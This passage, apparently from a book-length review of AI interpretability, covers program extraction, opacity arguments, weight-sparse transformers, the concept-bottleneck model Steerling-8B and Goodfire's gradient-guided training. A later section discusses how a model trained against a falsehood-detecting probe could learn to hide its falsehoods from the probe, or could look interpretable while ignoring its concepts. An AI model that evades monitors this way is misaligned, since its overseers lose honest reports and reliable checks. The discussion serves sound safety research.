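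MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, could not solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the method failed on almost half the tasks even with tiny networks that made no errors. It extracted a program for running addition modulo 3 but not for modulo 4 to 8. Sometimes noisy hidden states put a few wrong entries into the lookup table. In other cases, the network used continuously varying quantities and had no separate states to group.

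Successful extractions didn't always produce readable code either. Michaud and colleagues print two programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list, one extracted with the simplifying step and one without it. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them. The unsimplified one starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them with rules such as "a + b − e − 187". Both programs give the right answer every time. The unsimplified program is only 14 lines long and explains faithfully and completely what the network computes, but a reader would struggle to guess its purpose.

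### Do readable learners become unreadable?

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth argued that capable learners tend to become opaque in this way. Wyeth suggests that someone could write a fairly short and clear algorithm for intelligence, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. Wyeth calls the argument intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

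Part of that support is a theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Wyeth suggests that language models fit this pattern, because the enormous trained model, not the code that trained it, picks up new patterns from a prompt. Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. As a commenter explains, the faster programs gain their speed from tables of stored answers that no program could compute. This makes the theorem a weak guide to what ordinary learning systems do.

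A learner's knowledge may also be hard to read because it is compressed. Knowledge compressed as far as possible has no patterns left that would allow further compression, so it looks random to people who don't know the language it uses. People who do know the language can still find it easy to read. For example, "AB 500 times" replaces a thousand letters and has little left to remove, but anyone who knows English can follow it. The risk that people can't read what a learner produces is therefore greatest when the learner invents its own language.

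AXIOM can't do that, because its builders fixed the meaning of each kind of number. In at least one game, the number of components in its recurrent model fell sharply during training as it merged them. This is only weak evidence against the idea that every learner drifts towards noise, because the games are so simple that a few general rules cover them. Legg's theorem implies that a version able to handle a richer world would have to grow, and a very long list of readable components would leave AXIOM's users in the same position as Cyc's. The Loughborough prototype has learned too little to test the argument. But as one commenter cautioned, very simple systems that change over time can behave unpredictably, so the prototype's transparent structure doesn't guarantee transparent behaviour.

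The learned programs support Wyeth's conclusion better than they support the reasons Wyeth gives for it. Neither c14 nor the strange program for adding five numbers contains much knowledge, and neither is as short as it could be in any useful sense. They are hard to read because a search kept whatever scored well, which is Flint's explanation. That explanation is more hopeful than Wyeth's, since someone found a clear alternative in both cases. Nobody has yet found one for large bodies of knowledge, where Wyeth's argument is strongest.

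Wyeth concludes that starting with a short algorithm may add little safety once the system has rewritten itself, and that what the system optimises for matters more. A commenter replied that a well-understood design can at least rule out particular failures, but that a safe system has to rule out all of them.

### How programs change as they evolve

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measures how programs change during a long search, using 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each run lasting 100 rounds. In mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In programming-contest tasks, which began with long programs, neither length nor the number of constants changed much.

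The constants are a worse sign for readability than the length. Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of change, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their constants, using 24 trials for each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. Much of the later progress therefore came from finding better numbers. Readers usually can't learn why a well-tuned number has the value it does, which was also a weakness of the old Stockfish evaluation.

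About 30% of the lines that the systems added to these programs were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. When the researchers repeated the prompts behind 36 improvements, they almost never got the same program, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Chance strongly influenced which solution a run produced, as it does when networks are trained from different seeds.

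None of these measurements directly shows whether people can understand the programs, and growth over 100 rounds was modest. Users can also ask for simplicity; Novikov and colleagues mention that a language model can grade it as part of each program's score. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. It examines the simplest programs that fitted the data well rather than the best-fitting ones, and treats even these as hypotheses about how the players decide.

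Other work from 2026 suggests that users often need help understanding the programs these systems produce. *EvoMaestro* (2026) presents a tool for scientists and engineers who can judge an idea in their own field but may struggle to connect it with the generated code and its results. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), a mathematician recalls that overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that far outperformed the team's earlier ones, and nobody knew why it worked. The team then had to "decompile" the Python into something with human meaning. Interpretability researchers do much the same with a trained network, but the mathematicians could start from code in a language they knew.

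## Language models trained to be readable

Nobody has found a program that writes fluent English and is short enough for a person to read, and the strongest language models are all neural networks. Some researchers have therefore kept gradient descent but restricted the networks it can produce, either by removing most of a network's connections or by making the network base its predictions on concepts that people have named.

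### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so the network can spread one concept over many neurons without penalty. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues removed most of these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, their program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then a shrinking share over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.

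The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The set had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (an ordinary network, with few zero weights) that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

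### Closing a quotation mark

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the sparse model's first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the position where the quoted text has to end.

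Suppose the first neuron gives the opening quotation mark a score of 5 and the nine other tokens a score of 0. An attention head turns scores into shares by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the quotation mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes either +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model produces.

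The complete circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, which are neurons or single channels that a layer reads or writes. Its main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine within the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks nested lists, whose six channels have 283 connections.

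The nested-list circuit does show how useful a good explanation can be. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If a nested list has two opening brackets and a flat list has one, the averages after ten tokens are 0.2 and 0.1, which the model can distinguish. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, the same as the flat list's after ten. The researchers predicted that long nested lists would cause errors, and they did, including in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets. These findings meet the standard that the forum writer testingthewaters proposed, because reading the prompt alone would not have revealed either weakness.

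A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

The circuits still do not fully explain the models. In harder tasks, the models spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other jobs. Freezing the unused parts at their averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test would let those parts take any value they have on ordinary text, and in early experiments this was much harder to pass. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

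### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Part of the reason is that AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks, compared with about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never catch up with dense ones, because even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space to route each weight separately.

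Sparsity also makes models less capable. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. However, the researchers have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones, by training a sparse model alongside a dense one with "bridges" at each layer that translate one model's activations into the other's. In one test they gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's signal to mean a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code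 should end with a colon.

These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things in corresponding places, but two tests on a four-layer network are weak evidence. Each bridge also works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so whatever it fails to translate stays unexplained. The researchers suggest covering only a narrow, important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to limit the compute needed.

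### A layer of named concepts

A much less demanding restriction applies only to the last step of a prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates a set of named concepts and then predicts its answer from them. A bird classifier, for example, might estimate whether a bird has a red beak and webbed feet before it names the species.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model of this kind with 8 billion weights, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, sells the approach, and *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announces a platform built on the model. All results for Steerling-8B in the next few pages are the company's own unless another source is named.

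The company named the concepts by having a language model tag 44 million passages of text, then grouping the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model labeled the training text with these concepts. In a small blind test, people saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The company's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people wrote and 2.72 for names of similar concepts.

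Steerling-8B fills in missing words in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing one token after another. For each token, its transformer layers produce a list of numbers, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

final list = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Each concept has an arrow, which the model adds with a strength between 0 and 1. The roughly 100,000 discovered concepts have no names when training begins. In the finished model, at most 32 named concepts and 128 discovered ones contribute to a token. The score for each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list, so it also splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

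The three parts would add up to the original list even if the concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is whatever the concepts miss. Ameisen and colleagues' error nodes made their graphs match the original model in much the same way. The size of the remainder matters more than the exact sum. To keep the remainder small, the training program randomly deletes some of it, so that the model learns to rely on the concepts.

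### What bypasses the names

Madsen and colleagues' measure attributes 87.6% of the base model's predictions to concepts, and 89.3% after the model is trained to follow instructions. The measure counts discovered concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could read from the names.

The measure also doesn't distinguish contributions that raise a word's score from those that lower it. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered concepts subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. Together, the concepts account for 9 of the 10 points of movement, or 90%, but the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

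Guide Labs has given different impressions of how much the remainder matters. Its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Its August paper reports that training smaller models without a remainder reduced their ability enough that the team kept it. Both findings can be true if the remainder matters on other tasks or mainly during training.

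People also have to interpret the discovered concepts after training, as they do with SAE latents. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), a company essay updated in March 2026, lists some that are easy to recognise, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. These few examples don't show that most of the 100,000 concepts are as clear.

Even if every concept had an accurate name, the concept layer, which holds about 4% of the model's weights, would explain only the last step. The transformer below it determines which concepts to activate and is as hard to read as any other model's. A user might learn that the concept "medical advice" made a word more likely without learning why the model classified the question as medical. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable. Another feature links each output to training documents.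 The announcement says these documents "drove the output", but the paper says only that the model represents the documents and the output similarly.

### Steerling-8B on benchmarks

The table gives average scores, in per cent, for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. The base and instruction-following versions were scored on different sets of tests.

| Model | Base version, 7 tests | Instruction-following version, 6 tests |
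|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base version of Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers on average, although those peers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That description is fair, but the instruction-following version is 18 to 22 points behind its three best instruction-following peers.

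The table doesn't show how much readability alone reduces performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training, and that training had flaws. The team hid too many words during the later part of training and included too little mathematics and code. A further round of training with a better mixture raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%, with the concept layer still in place.

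A better comparison is between models that differ only in whether they have a concept layer. The team trained such pairs at several smaller sizes and found that the layer caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with computing power. One reason is that the list of concepts does not get longer as the model grows. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but would be under 1% of the largest models.

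This is the best evidence that a model can be made readable in this limited way without performing much worse. But all the paired models were far smaller than Steerling-8B, and the concept layer was too large for the smallest ones and worsened their results. This made the concept models seem to improve faster with size than they really do. Steerling-8B's final loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that the team's best formula predicted.

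### Editing a concept

Because each concept has its own arrow, a user can push the model toward a subject by adding that subject's arrow to the model's activations. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates this by steering responses to one general prompt toward five subjects. Researchers can steer ordinary models similarly, but they first have to estimate the arrow.

At first, Steerling-8B responded poorly. About a third of the concepts in a test did not activate however strongly the team added them, apparently because the model had never met such edits in training. The team then trained it to respond to them. A language model judged the results for 72 concepts, with 2 as the top score for each quality:

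| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Editing, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Editing, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Editing brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. A user who only wants the model to write about coffee may get better results by asking for that in the prompt. Editing is more useful when someone else controls the prompt, or when the aim is to keep the model from writing about a subject.

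Suppressing a concept can make unrelated words appear. Suppose an arrow for academic publishing adds 2 to the score of "journal" and subtracts 1 from the score of "problem". Removing the arrow lowers the score of "journal" by 2 but also raises the score of "problem" by 1. Madsen and colleagues saw this happen and changed the method to lower only the scores that the concept had raised.

Adebayo says that suppressing the responsible concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than training on 10,000 labelled examples did. At 29%, the model would still need other safeguards. There is little independent evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

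### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept layer can mislead people even if its arithmetic is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" whose value also encodes gender, a problem researchers call leakage. The concept's calculated effect on a word would be correct, but the reader would wrongly attribute all of it to sports.

It happens easily because the values are continuous. Suppose a classifier has to tell tigers from zebras using only the concept "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept shouldn't help. But if the network gives tigers 0.8 and zebras 0.9, the next stage can separate them perfectly. Rounding both values to 1 removes the hidden signal.

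*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) showed this with artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model that used continuous values was still highly accurate. With rounded values, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the same idea into a measure:

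leakage = uncertainty about the answer given the rounded values − uncertainty given the continuous values as well

If tigers and zebras are equally common, knowing that an animal is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty about which it is, the same as a coin toss. The continuous values remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

Other tests look for accuracy that the concepts can't explain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the model's values for them predict the answer better than the true labels do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives each training image the concept labels of another image and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the image, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which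 is 10% on a dataset with ten kinds of image. The design it proposes passed this test, but another design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

Steerling-8B has several possible routes for leakage. Its concepts have continuous values, and the discovered concepts and the remainder both bypass the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage but still treats such bypasses as a direct route for hidden information. There is a practical case for tolerating some leakage, because 33,000 named concepts can't cover everything a language model has to represent, but leakage makes the explanations less reliable.

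Guide Labs tried to limit leakage by replacing the model's own concept values with the true labels during training, so that the output stage would learn to use the labels' meaning. It replaced all of them at first, then half, and by the end none, since users' text comes without labels. The later training could therefore have reintroduced leakage. The company also penalised overlap between the named and discovered concepts, but its measure of overlap detects only linear relationships, and rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during the final instruction training. None of the paper's four interpretability measures is a leakage test like those above. Retraining Steerling-8B on shuffled labels would be expensive, but the company could run this test on one of its smaller models.

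### Guiding what a network learns

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, wants to use interpretability tools during training without fixing the form of the network in advance. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design". At each training step, the tools would show what the network is about to learn from an example, and developers would choose which parts of that to keep.

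The essay gives the example of a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic but also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire takes the dot product of the gradient with each SAE latent's direction, weighted by how active the latent is. This shows which features the training step would strengthen, including unintended ones such as beginning sentences with "So". A developer could then keep the improvement in arithmetic and reject the pirate voice.

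Deleting the pirate arrow from the gradient does not work, because training still rewards pirate speech and the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay does not describe them in detail. Goodfire also says that current methods can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

The same problem underlies the main objection to this kind of training. Suppose developers train a probe to detect false statements from a model's activations, and then train the model not to trigger the probe. The model could learn to tell the truth, or to represent falsehoods in a form that the probe misses. Either would lower the loss, but the second would leave developers with a dishonest model and a probe that no longer detects its false statements.

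Goodfire's answer, which it has tried on invented facts, is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes the text that the model in training produces, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Rearranging the trained model's own activations therefore can't change the probe's result unless it also changes the text. Goodfire reports that this method reduced invented facts and held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. This defence is sensible but incomplete, because the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise, such as false statements about a subject that the copy learned little about.

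Developers may also lose an independent check on a model when they use their interpretability tools to train it. Goodfire suggests training with fast tools, such as SAEs, and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions, in which case a model that evades one could evade the others, and it calls all such solutions hypothetical for now.

*Steerling-8B*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to Guide Labs' model. The model's training rewards concept values that match the labels, so the model might come to look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This is too strong, because the concepts' arrows feed into the score of every word. But the lower layers could compute an answer without using the concepts and then activate concepts that fit it. The objection applies less to weight-sparse models,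 because a weight of zero can't carry a hidden signal, even a useful one, and their training doesn't reward satisfying a detector.

### Distance from the strongest models

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model with their method. They hope to build one at the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, and to search it for patterns that larger networks share. The 2026 work on single weights also used small models.

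Madsen and colleagues are more ambitious and say their results suggest that an interpretable model could match the strongest ones, but their August 2026 paper is still about the 8-billion-weight model. Its instruction-following version solved 10.4% of the problems on a test of harder mathematics, compared with 29.6% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026. A larger Steerling would probably close some of that gap, since most of the shortfall may come from limited training, but it would also have a larger transformer to explain below the concept layer.

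Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting also depends on how readable ordinary networks turn out to be. If Cammarata is right that most of their neurons already have one clear job, being able to name what each part does is less of an advantage, and the main benefit of a sparse model is that it uses so few parts for each task. Gao and colleagues have shown this only for tasks as simple as closing a quotation mark. They expect complex behaviour to involve very large circuits even if all goes well, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.
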